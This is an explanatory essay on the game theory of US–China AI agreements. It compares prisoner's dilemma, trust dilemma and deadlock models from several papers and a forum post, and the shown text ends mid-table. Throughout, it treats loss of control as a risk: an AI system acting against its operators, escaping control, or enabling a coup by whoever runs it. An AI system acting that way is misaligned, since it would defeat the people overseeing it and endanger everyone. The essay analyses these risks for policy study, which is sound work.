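# Whether international AI agreements serve each state's self-interest

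## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules under which governments limit how they and the companies they regulate build and use AI systems. Researchers propose such rules because they expect powerful AI to bring serious dangers along with its benefits: accidents, misuse, unintended military escalation, and loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. The proposals depend above all on the United States and China, which lead in the technology and treat each other as rivals.

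No court or police force has authority over these countries. States therefore rely on reciprocity to enforce arms control, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make their claims checkable. Each side keeps to the terms because the other does, but may break them if it sees an advantage. An AI agreement would also have to rely on reciprocity to last.

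The argument that an agreement could last is that a state would rather have no limits on its own work, but would accept limits before it would let its rival pull ahead. If the only way to stop the rival is to accept the same limit, doing so may be in the state's interest. The state need not care about the rival's welfare or humanity's, or believe the rival's promises.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of why the risk of abstaining matters. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly every mental task, carries a 10 percent risk of a loss of control that threatens human survival. Suppose it also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build such a system if America abstains, and considers Chinese dominance just as bad as loss of control. A government that puts its own survival first will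 then build the system, despite the danger to everyone. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 percent to 5, abstaining would become safer for Washington, even with no increase in goodwill or trust.

Whether real states are in that position depends on four questions:

1. Does each state prefer mutual restraint (both keep to the limit) to mutual racing (both develop AI as fast as they can, with less spent on safety)?
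2. Does each prefer complying to cheating?
3. Can each see the other's cheating in time?
4. Is the response credible, so that a would-be cheat expects the other side to carry it out?

A state that would cheat if it could do so undetected may prefer to comply if it would be caught early and the response would be damaging. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) gives the current version of the claim, which is that a country holding back alone is exposed, that both countries benefit if both hold back, and that the agreement lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In the model, a government that catches the other cheating restarts its own programme only if recovering its position is worth the extra cost and danger. If it isn't, the threat to restart is not credible, and the other government can work that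 out before it cheats.

### Cooperation between enemies

This way of thinking comes from the nuclear arms race. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies over their military forces. In their best-known passage, reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they write that the relationship with a potential enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition." They argue that both sides have an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

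Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could bargain over something. The political scientist Robert Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the new idea was that the two sides had common interests in military policy itself, where most people had expected the sharpest conflict.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that the two sides' common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith." He suspected that they might have to admit their distrust before they could see that interest clearly. His example was the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a signed agreement or any right to inspect. Each gave up some improvement in its weapons in return for the same from the other, and each would probably have resumed testing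 if the other had. Schelling called that expectation the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, though it did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming testing in 1961.

American officers reasoned similarly. In *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, General Nathan Twining set out a policy of basing agreements with Moscow on a balance of advantages, with safeguards against evasion, and never on good will. Washington was to make no advance concessions in the hope that the Soviets would reciprocate.

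### The security dilemma

States often arm even when both sides would gain from restraint. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the explanation that most later writers start from. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis called the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, so it threatened other countries whether or not Britain meant it to.

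Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be an extreme case. People who want America to be the first to build it describe the project as a defence of democracy. Russia or China would see a system that might disable their nuclear deterrents, and they might attack the data centres before it was finished.

Jervis saw the danger of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not, as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that could not survive a betrayal has to act on the first ambiguous sign, while others can wait and see. He also noted that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may not last. Later writers treat this as part of the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

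Jervis himself raised a standing objection to reasoning from the security dilemma, which is that it describes states that mainly want to be safe, while some states want to expand. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances and that fair terms would satisfy him, and their policy contributed to a war that devastated Europe. A state that offers restraint has to judge which kind of rival it faces, and the theory provides no way to do so.

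### How to read a payoff table

Game theory can describe these situations exactly. In this example, two states, A and B, can each either restrain their AI development or race, so there are four possible outcomes, each shown in one cell of a table. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. A payoff is a number for how much a state values the outcome, and higher is better. All the numbers here are illustrative.

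**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each column fixes B's choice, so A's better option is the one with the higher payoff for A in that column. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way. Comparing B's payoffs along the rows gives the same result, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have had 3 under mutual restraint. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone.

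Signing an agreement does not by itself change these payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to make cheating worse for a state than complying, usually by ensuring that a state which races does not race alone for long. Suppose the payoffs recur every year. A hidden breach gains A one point a year (4 instead of 3). Once B discovers it and races too, A loses one point a year (2 instead of 3). One year of successful cheating followed by ten years of open racing therefore leaves A nine points worse off than if it had complied. The result changes if a year's head start is enough to win permanently, because A then faces no later punishment. The time available for a response therefore matters a great deal in AI.

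**Trust dilemma**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because a lone racer still risks losing control of what it builds. A prefers to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). The table has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer mutual restraint. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. In Jervis's telling, a hunter might do so because he doubts the others, or just because he suspects they doubt him.

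An agreement in this game has to give each side enough confidence that the other will show restraint, but it has little need to punish anyone. Using the payoffs in the table, if A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half. If being exploited is a disaster, worth −10 instead of 1, A needs to be about 92 percent sure of B's restraint. The preference for mutual restraint is as strong as before, but a modest doubt is now enough to start a race.

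Jervis thought inspection could help a great deal, because it calms immediate fears and gives warning of later threats. Dividing one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because a betrayal at any single step does little harm. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma in which both powers should prefer that nobody race, because racing risks war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic government at home. They assume that governments understand these dangers and put survival first.

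**Deadlock**

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. B has the same preferences as in the trust dilemma and would welcome an agreement, but A would not. A gets 3 from a race and only 2 from restraint, perhaps because it expects to win. Perfect inspection would not help, because A does not want mutual restraint even if B complies. An agreement has to give A something else, such as a trade concession, or cover a narrower subject on which A does gain. Otherwise, A has to change its mind about what a race would bring.

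Analysts disagree on whether a race would be worse than slowing down. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, uncertain period before such systems arrive, when each power guesses at what the other has, and that a faster and more open race might be more stable. A government that accepted her view would have reason to prefer mutual racing. Miles Brundage argues, in effect, that speed is the danger, because competitors already cut corners on safety and the consequences will grow with the systems. The editors leave the dispute open. It matters for the first of the four questions because, if Kreps is right about the source of instability, states lose one of the main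 reasons to agree on a slower pace.

Jervis also considered the case where mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, which makes the game Chicken. A state that expects its rival to race has to hold back, because a shared disaster is worse than being exploited. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will never yield. Great danger by itself does not produce cooperation, and a government that openly says how much it fears a race may invite its rival to exploit that fear.

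### What an agreement might limit

"An AI agreement" can mean several quite different bargains, and the same two states may be in a different game for each.

The most ambitious proposals limit the training of the most capable systems. Gan's example is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI systems reach the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI systems, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. The possible gain is large because the shared danger is large. The temptation to cheat is also large, because a state that secretly continued might gain a decisive advantage, a lead big enough to dominate its rivals.

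Another kind of agreement restricts particular military uses of AI but not the underlying research. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists, as one possibility, agreements to keep AI systems from escalating a military conflict that neither side intended. Schelling found that rivals keep more easily to clear-cut limits, such as no nuclear weapons at all, than to limits of degree. This suggests an advantage of banning one named use, since such a ban can be clearer than a ceiling on how capable a system may be, which is harder to define and harder for outsiders to observe.

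The least demanding agreements require states to report AI incidents to each other, as through the channel that Washington announced after a summit with Beijing in September 2026. A state that hides an accident gains something, but hardly dominance over its rival. But reporting doesn't change either state's AI capabilities, so a state that signs only this kind of agreement gives up little and doesn't limit its rival.

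Modest agreements may still help make larger ones possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that if the major powers began tracking AI chips now, secret data centres would be much less likely later. On that view, early steps are worth taking even for governments that have not decided whether they want a pause.

### What a state's interest includes

A state's self-interest includes at least survival, wealth and relative power, which can conflict. Rivals have the most in common on survival, since a war or a loss of control over AI could ruin both. Both can also gain financially from a bargain. Schelling noted that two states can save money if both forgo measures that would cancel each other out.

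The claim is harder to defend when states care about relative power. If a state cared only about its share of world power, every gain for its rival would be its own loss, and there would be nothing to trade. Gan's model avoids this problem by assuming that a pause lowers both countries' risks and costs while each keeps its share of strategic control. The state that is ahead may find that attractive, but the state behind may see a treaty that makes its inferiority permanent, and its payoffs could then be those of deadlock.

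The tables also simplify each state into one person with one set of preferences. Jervis observed that cooperation gets harder when a military-industrial complex profits from arms, even if the country as a whole might gain from restraint. He credited the sudden progress in arms control at the end of the Cold War more to change inside the Soviet Union under Gorbachev than to clever treaty design. Katzke and Futerman worry that whoever controlled a superintelligent system would hold enormous power over their fellow citizens, so the few people running such a project might gain from a race that was bad for their country.

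Governments act on what they believe the payoffs to be. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a leader who feared that a rival would soon be capable of one might attack to prevent it.

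## What one-shot models say about mutual restraint

Researchers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, where a state benefits from cheating on a restrained rival, or a trust dilemma, where it doesn't. They disagree mostly because they make a few different assumptions about what a state gains by racing alone and how much danger that creates.

In the three main models, two similar states each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. The models leave out detection, punishment and reputation, so they can only show whether each state prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing, and whether it prefers complying to cheating when the other side complies.

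### Slower or faster AGI

The most explicit of the three comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. They assume exactly one country will build AGI, so the only open questions are which country will build it and how carefully.

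The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*. The other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the first country's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is between zero and one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. The table shows Country 1's expected payoffs, where a country "restrains" if it keeps the baseline pace and "races" if it accelerates. Country 2's payoffs mirror them.

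| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | ½*A* + ½*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Country 1 races | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | ½*A* + ½*B* − *c* |

Suppose Country 2 shows restraint. If Country 1 races, its chance of the larger payoff rises from one half to 1 − *x*. This raises its expected payoff by *G* = (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting the cost *c* of racing. Country 1 gains from racing only if *G* is larger than *c*.

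If Country 2 races, Country 1 again gains *G* by racing, but this time it loses nothing extra, because Country 2 has already exposed both countries to *c*. Racing is therefore the better reply to a racing rival as long as coming first is worth more than coming second.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if *G* is larger than *c*, and a trust dilemma if *G* is smaller. Abraham and colleagues say that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma if both governments think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. Despite the title of their report, they do not claim that the race meets this condition.

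To illustrate the boundary, suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼, so that racing alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. *G* is then a quarter of 8, or 2. If *c* is 1, a country gets 7 from racing alone, 6 from mutual restraint, 5 from mutual racing and 3 from restraining alone, which is the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, racing alone yields only 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma.

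The danger has to outweigh only the value of the extra chance of winning that comes from speed, which is less than the whole prize. Even if a state that raced alone were certain to win, *G* would be half the gap between first and second place, or 4 in the example. But *c* is an average over good and bad outcomes. If haste adds a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, *c* exceeds 2 only if the loss from the catastrophe is more than 20, or two and a half times the gap. If haste adds just 1 percent, the loss has to be more than 25 times the gap.

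Crossing the boundary does not guarantee an agreement, because each country also needs enough confidence in the other. Given the table, Country 1 should show restraint only if it thinks the probability that Country 2 will do the same is above *G*/*c*. That threshold is two thirds when *c* is 3 and about 91 percent when *c* is 2.2, so two governments that only slightly prefer restraint would each need to be nearly certain that the other will show it. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, even where both countries want to cooperate.

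Their result also depends on assuming the same cost whether one country accelerates or both do, which they list among the model's simplifications. In their appendix, they treat Chicken as unrealistic because, within the model, it would require odd conditions, such as the careful country being more likely to finish first. Chicken becomes more realistic if a second racer adds danger of its own. Suppose *G* is 2, the first country to accelerate adds a cost of 1, and the second adds a further 3, perhaps because a close contest makes both cut more corners. Each country would then race against a restrained rival and hold back against a racing one.

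If coming second were an advantage, however, neither country would have a reason to accelerate. This would happen if a follower could copy the leader's work cheaply enough that *B* exceeded *A*, making *G* negative.

### When AGI may take many rounds to arrive

Countries can change their AI policy over time, so Abraham and colleagues extend the model to multiple rounds. In each round, both countries choose a pace, and AGI either arrives or does not. Its arrival ends the game, so the players can't always punish each other later, as they could in an ordinary repeated game.

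Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let *C* be the return per round to each country when both restrain, *F* the return to a country that races alone, and *M* the return to each when both race. Let *s* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. The expected number of rounds without AGI is *s*/(1 − *s*), which is 9 if *s* is 90 percent and 0.25 if *s* is 20 percent.

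If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

*G* − *c* < (*s*/(1 − *s*)) × (*C* − *F*).

The left side is what a country gains when AGI arrives if it has raced alone, and the right side is what it gives up until then. So even if the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can hold if careful development earns more than racing alone before AGI arrives. That might happen if customers paid more for reliable systems, but Abraham and colleagues do not estimate the returns from careful development or from racing alone.

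Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. In one version, both restrain until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Mutual restraint now holds if

*c* + (*s*/(1 − *s*)) × (*C* − *M*) > (1 − *s*)*G* + *s*(*F* − *M*).

A state that cheats has better odds of winning if AGI arrives in that same round. Otherwise, it gets one round of higher returns. In every later round it loses the higher returns of mutual restraint, and cheating also triggers the cost *c*.

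The one-shot game was a prisoner's dilemma when *G* = 2 and *c* = 1. This example keeps those values and sets *C* = 1, *F* = 1.2 and *M* = 0.8. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, the left side is 2.8 and the right side is about 0.6, so both countries keep to the agreement. If the chance is 80 percent, the left side is about 1.1 and the right side is about 1.7, so each country would rather cheat.

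The danger and the prize are the same in both cases, which differ only in how soon the countries expect AGI. Abraham and colleagues hold that expectation fixed and leave changes in it to future work, but the comparison suggests that an agreement might become harder to keep as AGI gets closer, which is also when it would matter most.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

Katzke and Futerman instead consider whether a state should start a project to build superintelligence at all. They argue that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race imply that a race would be too dangerous to pursue.

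Katzke and Futerman make two assumptions that they acknowledge they don't argue for. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to increase military power suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it succeeded. It would also have to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second assumption is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

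On those assumptions, they argue, a race would risk war, loss of control and a takeover at home. A rival might try a limited cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear attack, hoping to stop the project without a full-scale war. Secrecy would offer little protection, because a project of that size would be hard to hide. Espionage makes the leading state's position worse, because rivals erase its lead if they can steal the research and have more reason to attack if they can't.

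Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes loss of control worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. A system able to defeat the world's armies would threaten its builder's survival if it escaped control, and a sudden leap to that level of capability would leave little time to develop methods of control. The same advantage would also make it far easier for whoever ran the system to stage a coup.

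They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with the payoffs 10, 2, 1 and 0. Their table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, it would describe states that restrain whatever the other does, which isn't what their text says. With Country 1's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
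| Country 1 races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that Country 2 shows restraint. Country 1's expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is therefore better if *p* is larger than 1/9. On these numbers, a government should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat, as long as the chance of restraint is more than about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman accordingly say that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

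The payoffs are in this order because a state that cares only about survival, and sees a serious chance that its own project would destroy it, prefers that nobody build. But Katzke and Futerman give no argument for the sizes of the payoffs, and the figure of 1/9 comes entirely from those sizes.

We can check the sizes of the payoffs by calculating them from the motive that Katzke and Futerman assume. Suppose a government cares only about avoiding two outcomes, a disaster from its own project and a rival's superintelligence. Let *r* be the chance that a project ends in disaster for its builder. Under mutual restraint, the government is safe. If it builds alone, it is safe with probability 1 − *r*. If both build and each has an even chance of finishing first, it is safe with probability (1 − *r*)/2. If only the rival builds, it isn't safe at all. Restraint is then the better choice if *p*,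 the chance that the rival also restrains itself, is larger than (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

The payoffs 10, 2, 1 and 0 match this pattern exactly when *r* is 80 percent. Yet Katzke and Futerman put the risk of losing control at 10 percent in their example of an American government deciding whether to build. At that level, *p* has to be above 82 percent. War and a domestic takeover would add to the total risk, but even at 50 percent, the government would need to believe its rival was at least 33 percent likely to show restraint. Their argument for a trust dilemma still holds, but the claim that weak verification would be enough holds only if building is extremely dangerous.

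The payoff for building alone is the hardest to defend. Part of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe comes from competition, which pushes states to move money from safety to speed. A state whose rival had stopped would be under less pressure and could take more care, and it would face war only if the rival found out in time. Its risk would therefore be lower than in an open race, which makes cheating more attractive.

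One-shot models also leave out any value a government places on dominance for its own sake. A government that puts survival first values dominance only for the safety it brings, so any risk of destroying itself is enough to make it prefer mutual restraint. But a government might accept some risk if it wants dominance for its own sake.

If winning the AI race would not give a state a decisive advantage, the argument is somewhat weaker, but so is the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that losing would then be much less frightening.

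### How likely doom has to be

In August 2026, a philosophy teacher posted *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. The author assigns a separate value to winning the race, and can therefore ask how great the danger must be before a state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

The post answers a common argument for racing. The commentator Hunter Ash had written that nuclear deterrence works because countries can build weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. He argued that a country that stops therefore cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds, and that deterrence would work only if the probability of doom were well above 50 percent.

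In the post's model, a state that wins the race with a system it can control gains *W*, and the loser loses the same amount. If the winner can't control its system, both states suffer doom. Let *D* be the cost of doom as a positive number and *r* the chance that the winner loses control. If neither state builds, both get zero. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gains and losses from victory cancel out. Country 1's payoffs are then:

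| | Country 2 pauses | Country 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 pauses | 0 | −(1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* |
| Country 1 builds | (1 − *r*)*W* − *rD* | −*rD* |

If Country 2 builds, Country 1 always does better to build as well, because the danger is there either way and building at least gives it a chance to win. The kind of game therefore depends on the left column. If Country 2 pauses, Country 1 is tempted to build as long as (1 − *r*)*W* is larger than *rD*. The temptation disappears when the two are equal, and solving for *r* gives the crossover:

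*r* = *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a trust dilemma above it. The threshold is 50 percent if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, which seems to be the case Ash had in mind. It drops to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1 percent if doom is ninety-nine times as bad. The author considers nine times a conservative estimate, since doom means that people permanently lose control of the future and probably die out.

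The cost of losing the race doesn't appear in the formula because a state deciding whether to cheat on a rival that has stopped racing compares a risky victory with no race at all. The author concludes that fear of defeat can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

It can still prevent an agreement, because it affects how confident a state must be that its rival will pause. The same table implies that a state should pause only if it puts that probability above (1 − *r*)*W*/(*rD*). The last column of the next table gives this threshold when the risk of doom is 20 percent.

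| How bad doom is compared with how good winning is | Crossover | Confidence needed at a 20 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 80% | No confidence is enough |
| Equally bad | 50% | No confidence is enough |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 44% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 4% |

If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44 percent in the third row would rise to 62. Ash's point that a betrayed state cannot retaliate is therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence before stopping, though it doesn't show that cheating serves a state's interest.

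A commenter on the post also objected that winning could be at least as good as doom is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole accessible universe for its own ends. The commenter set this aside because leaders do not reason that way, but then suggested a more personal motive. A quick superintelligence might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that few people in government take life extension into account, though company heads might. The commenter expected officials to start thinking about it around the time they start taking extinction seriously.

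If leaders do value winning that highly, the crossover rises quickly. It reaches the 80 percent in the first row when they value winning four times as much as avoiding doom. The formula is still correct, but an agreement would then need leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill them.

The same commenter suggested that losing might not be so terrible, since a winner who shared many of the loser's values would probably leave a future the loser could accept. The author agreed that this would make losing less bad, and added that if the benefit of winning outweighs the harm of losing, both states prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause when the risk of doom is very low. The game is then a deadlock, and neither state would benefit from an agreement to pause.

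In the post's model, the first superintelligence determines the outcome, so only the winner's mistakes can cause doom. In a further exchange, the author accepted that a second project would add danger if a loser's uncontrolled system could also cause doom. At a high enough risk, each state would then hold back regardless of what the other did, so the states would not need to trust each other.

The author cites the heads of AI companies as evidence that the danger is above the crossover. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more. But governments sign the treaties, so we would need a government's own estimate to tell which game it is in. We would also need to know how it compares doom with victory, which is the other number in the formula.

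### A payoff that leaves out the danger

Some academics also defend the prisoner's dilemma model. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) study how fast AI work will outgrow people's ability to check it, and include a short model of geopolitical competition. In the model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number that measures how intense the rivalry is. They assume that making AI systems safer slows capability growth.

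A country with these preferences wants more capability whatever its rival does, so it spends as little on safety as it can. This follows directly from the payoff, which counts capability but omits disaster. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while the danger from a misaligned system lies in the future.

Their formula yields a prisoner's dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1. Suppose racing raises a country's capability by 1. If ψ is 1.5, mutual racing leaves each country with 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, which is worse than the zero it gets from mutual restraint. Each would still gain 1 by racing alone, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if ψ is 0.5, mutual racing gives each country +0.5. Both then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which makes the game a deadlock. Mutual restraint is preferable in that case only if the payoffs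 also include the danger.

The game can also change in the other direction. With ψ at 1.5, suppose that any race does 2 units of expected damage to each country through misaligned systems. Racing alone is then worth 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes a trust dilemma. Rivalry over relative power therefore raises the amount of danger a government has to recognise before restraint is in its interest, but doesn't rule restraint out.

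The choice of game affects which policy makes sense. Catalini and colleagues expect rivals to keep racing, so they propose that democracies band together and admit only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards to their markets. That would change what a country earns by cutting corners on safety. In a trust dilemma, governments would have more to gain from showing each other that they had stopped racing.

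Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that "arms race" is the right description, because going fast is not clearly good for a country, even an entirely selfish one.

### Slower AGI or none

The models disagree partly because they define cooperation differently. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, states that cooperate still develop AGI, but more slowly and carefully. In Katzke and Futerman's model and in the LessWrong post, cooperation means that nobody builds superintelligence.

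A state that breaks a slow-down agreement improves its odds in a contest that would have taken place anyway, from 50 to 75 percent in the first numerical example. A state that breaks a ban goes from having no chance at the prize to being the only one competing for it, so a ban gives more reason to cheat. But a ban also removes more danger than a slow-down, because it removes the risks of building superintelligence at any speed, not only those that come from haste.

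Whether a slowdown or a ban suits a government better depends partly on what it thinks causes the danger. If careful development would be safe, slowing down provides most of the benefit, and a ban would give up the gains from AGI for little extra safety. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, however slowly it is developed, slowing down mostly postpones the disaster.

Fear of coming second also affects the two agreements differently. Under a slow-down agreement, each country still has an even chance of coming second. The worse it is to be second, the larger the gap between *A* and *B*, and the more a country gains by speeding up. A state that considered domination by its rival as bad as extinction would gain little from a slower race that it might still lose. A ban that both sides kept would remove that risk.

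Violations of the two agreements would also differ in how easily a rival could detect them. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that satellites and other national means of surveillance could spot, although they warn that spreading the work over many sites might make it harder to detect. They also think such a project would be separate enough from the rest of the economy to ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman found between proving compliance and protecting secrets. An accelerated programme, as Abraham and colleagues describe it, may involve only moving staff and money away from reducing risk, which a rival would have trouble noticing.

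### The numbers nobody has measured

The models agree more than the papers' conclusions suggest. Under each model's main assumptions, a state that expects its rival to race should race too. The models differ on whether a state would cheat if its rival held back, which depends on a few quantities.

Researchers have tried hardest to estimate the probability of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which places the prisoner's dilemma within one of four possible strategic worlds, assumes a 15 percent risk from racing, based on surveys of AI researchers. But these surveys record opinions about an event that has never happened. The models also require different probabilities. Abraham and colleagues need the risk that haste adds, while the LessWrong author needs the total risk of building AI.

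There is hardly any evidence for the other inputs. Nobody has measured how much speed improves a country's chance of being first, or how much better it is to come first than second. Both depend on how quickly AI improves near the end of the race and how easily a follower can catch up. Weighing doom against victory is a value judgement, so technical research will not settle it.

How governments have behaved so far can't show whether two racing states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. To tell the games apart, we would have to know what each state would do if it were confident that the other had stopped, and neither has yet been in that position.

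Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If they don't, the less worried one decides the outcome. Suppose, in the first example, that Washington puts the harm from haste at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1, while both put the gain from racing alone at 2. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington would have preferred restraint, but should then race as well. The result is the same if their positions are reversed. Better evidence of danger would help bring about an agreement only if it persuaded the less worried government.

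## What leaders, followers and third countries stand to gain

The models in the previous section mostly treat the two states as equals. In practice, one state is ahead in AI, another is behind, and most countries are far behind both. An agreement that serves the leader may not serve the follower, and countries that never signed it can still undermine it.

### A race between a leader and a follower

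In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model a race between unequal states. Each state chooses once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system. A state that pauses works with maximum safety and, in the model, has no chance of losing control.

A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. The result then depends on four quantities:

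- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero if the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states, whichever of them built it.
- Uncertainty, *σ*, makes it harder to predict which state will win.

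If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as moving 0.15 ahead on the capability scale, which multiplies a state's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) by *k* = exp(0.15/*σ*).

Each state prefers to pause if *C* is above a threshold that depends on what its rival does. In the table of thresholds, *s* is the chance that a state that wins by racing keeps control, which is 85 percent.

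| | Leader pauses if *C* is above | Follower pauses if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − 1/*k*) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − 1/*k*) × *P* − 1 |
| Rival races | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*k* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (*k* − 1) × *P* − 1 |

The two columns differ only in the rival's chance of winning, which is 1 − *P* for the leader and *P* for the follower. A state that will probably lose has more to gain from speed, so the danger must be greater for the follower to pause than for the leader to.

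Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Suppose *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1, which makes *k* about 4.5. For equal states, the thresholds are 1.59 if the rival pauses and 8.86 if it races. If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it has an 88 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Its thresholds fall to −0.38 and 1.35, while the follower's rise to 3.56 and 16.4. The next table shows the outcomes at four values of *C*.

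| *C* | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (Preemption) | Both race (Preemption) |
| 2 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Leader pauses, follower races (Subversion) |
| 5 | Both pause or both race (Trust) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
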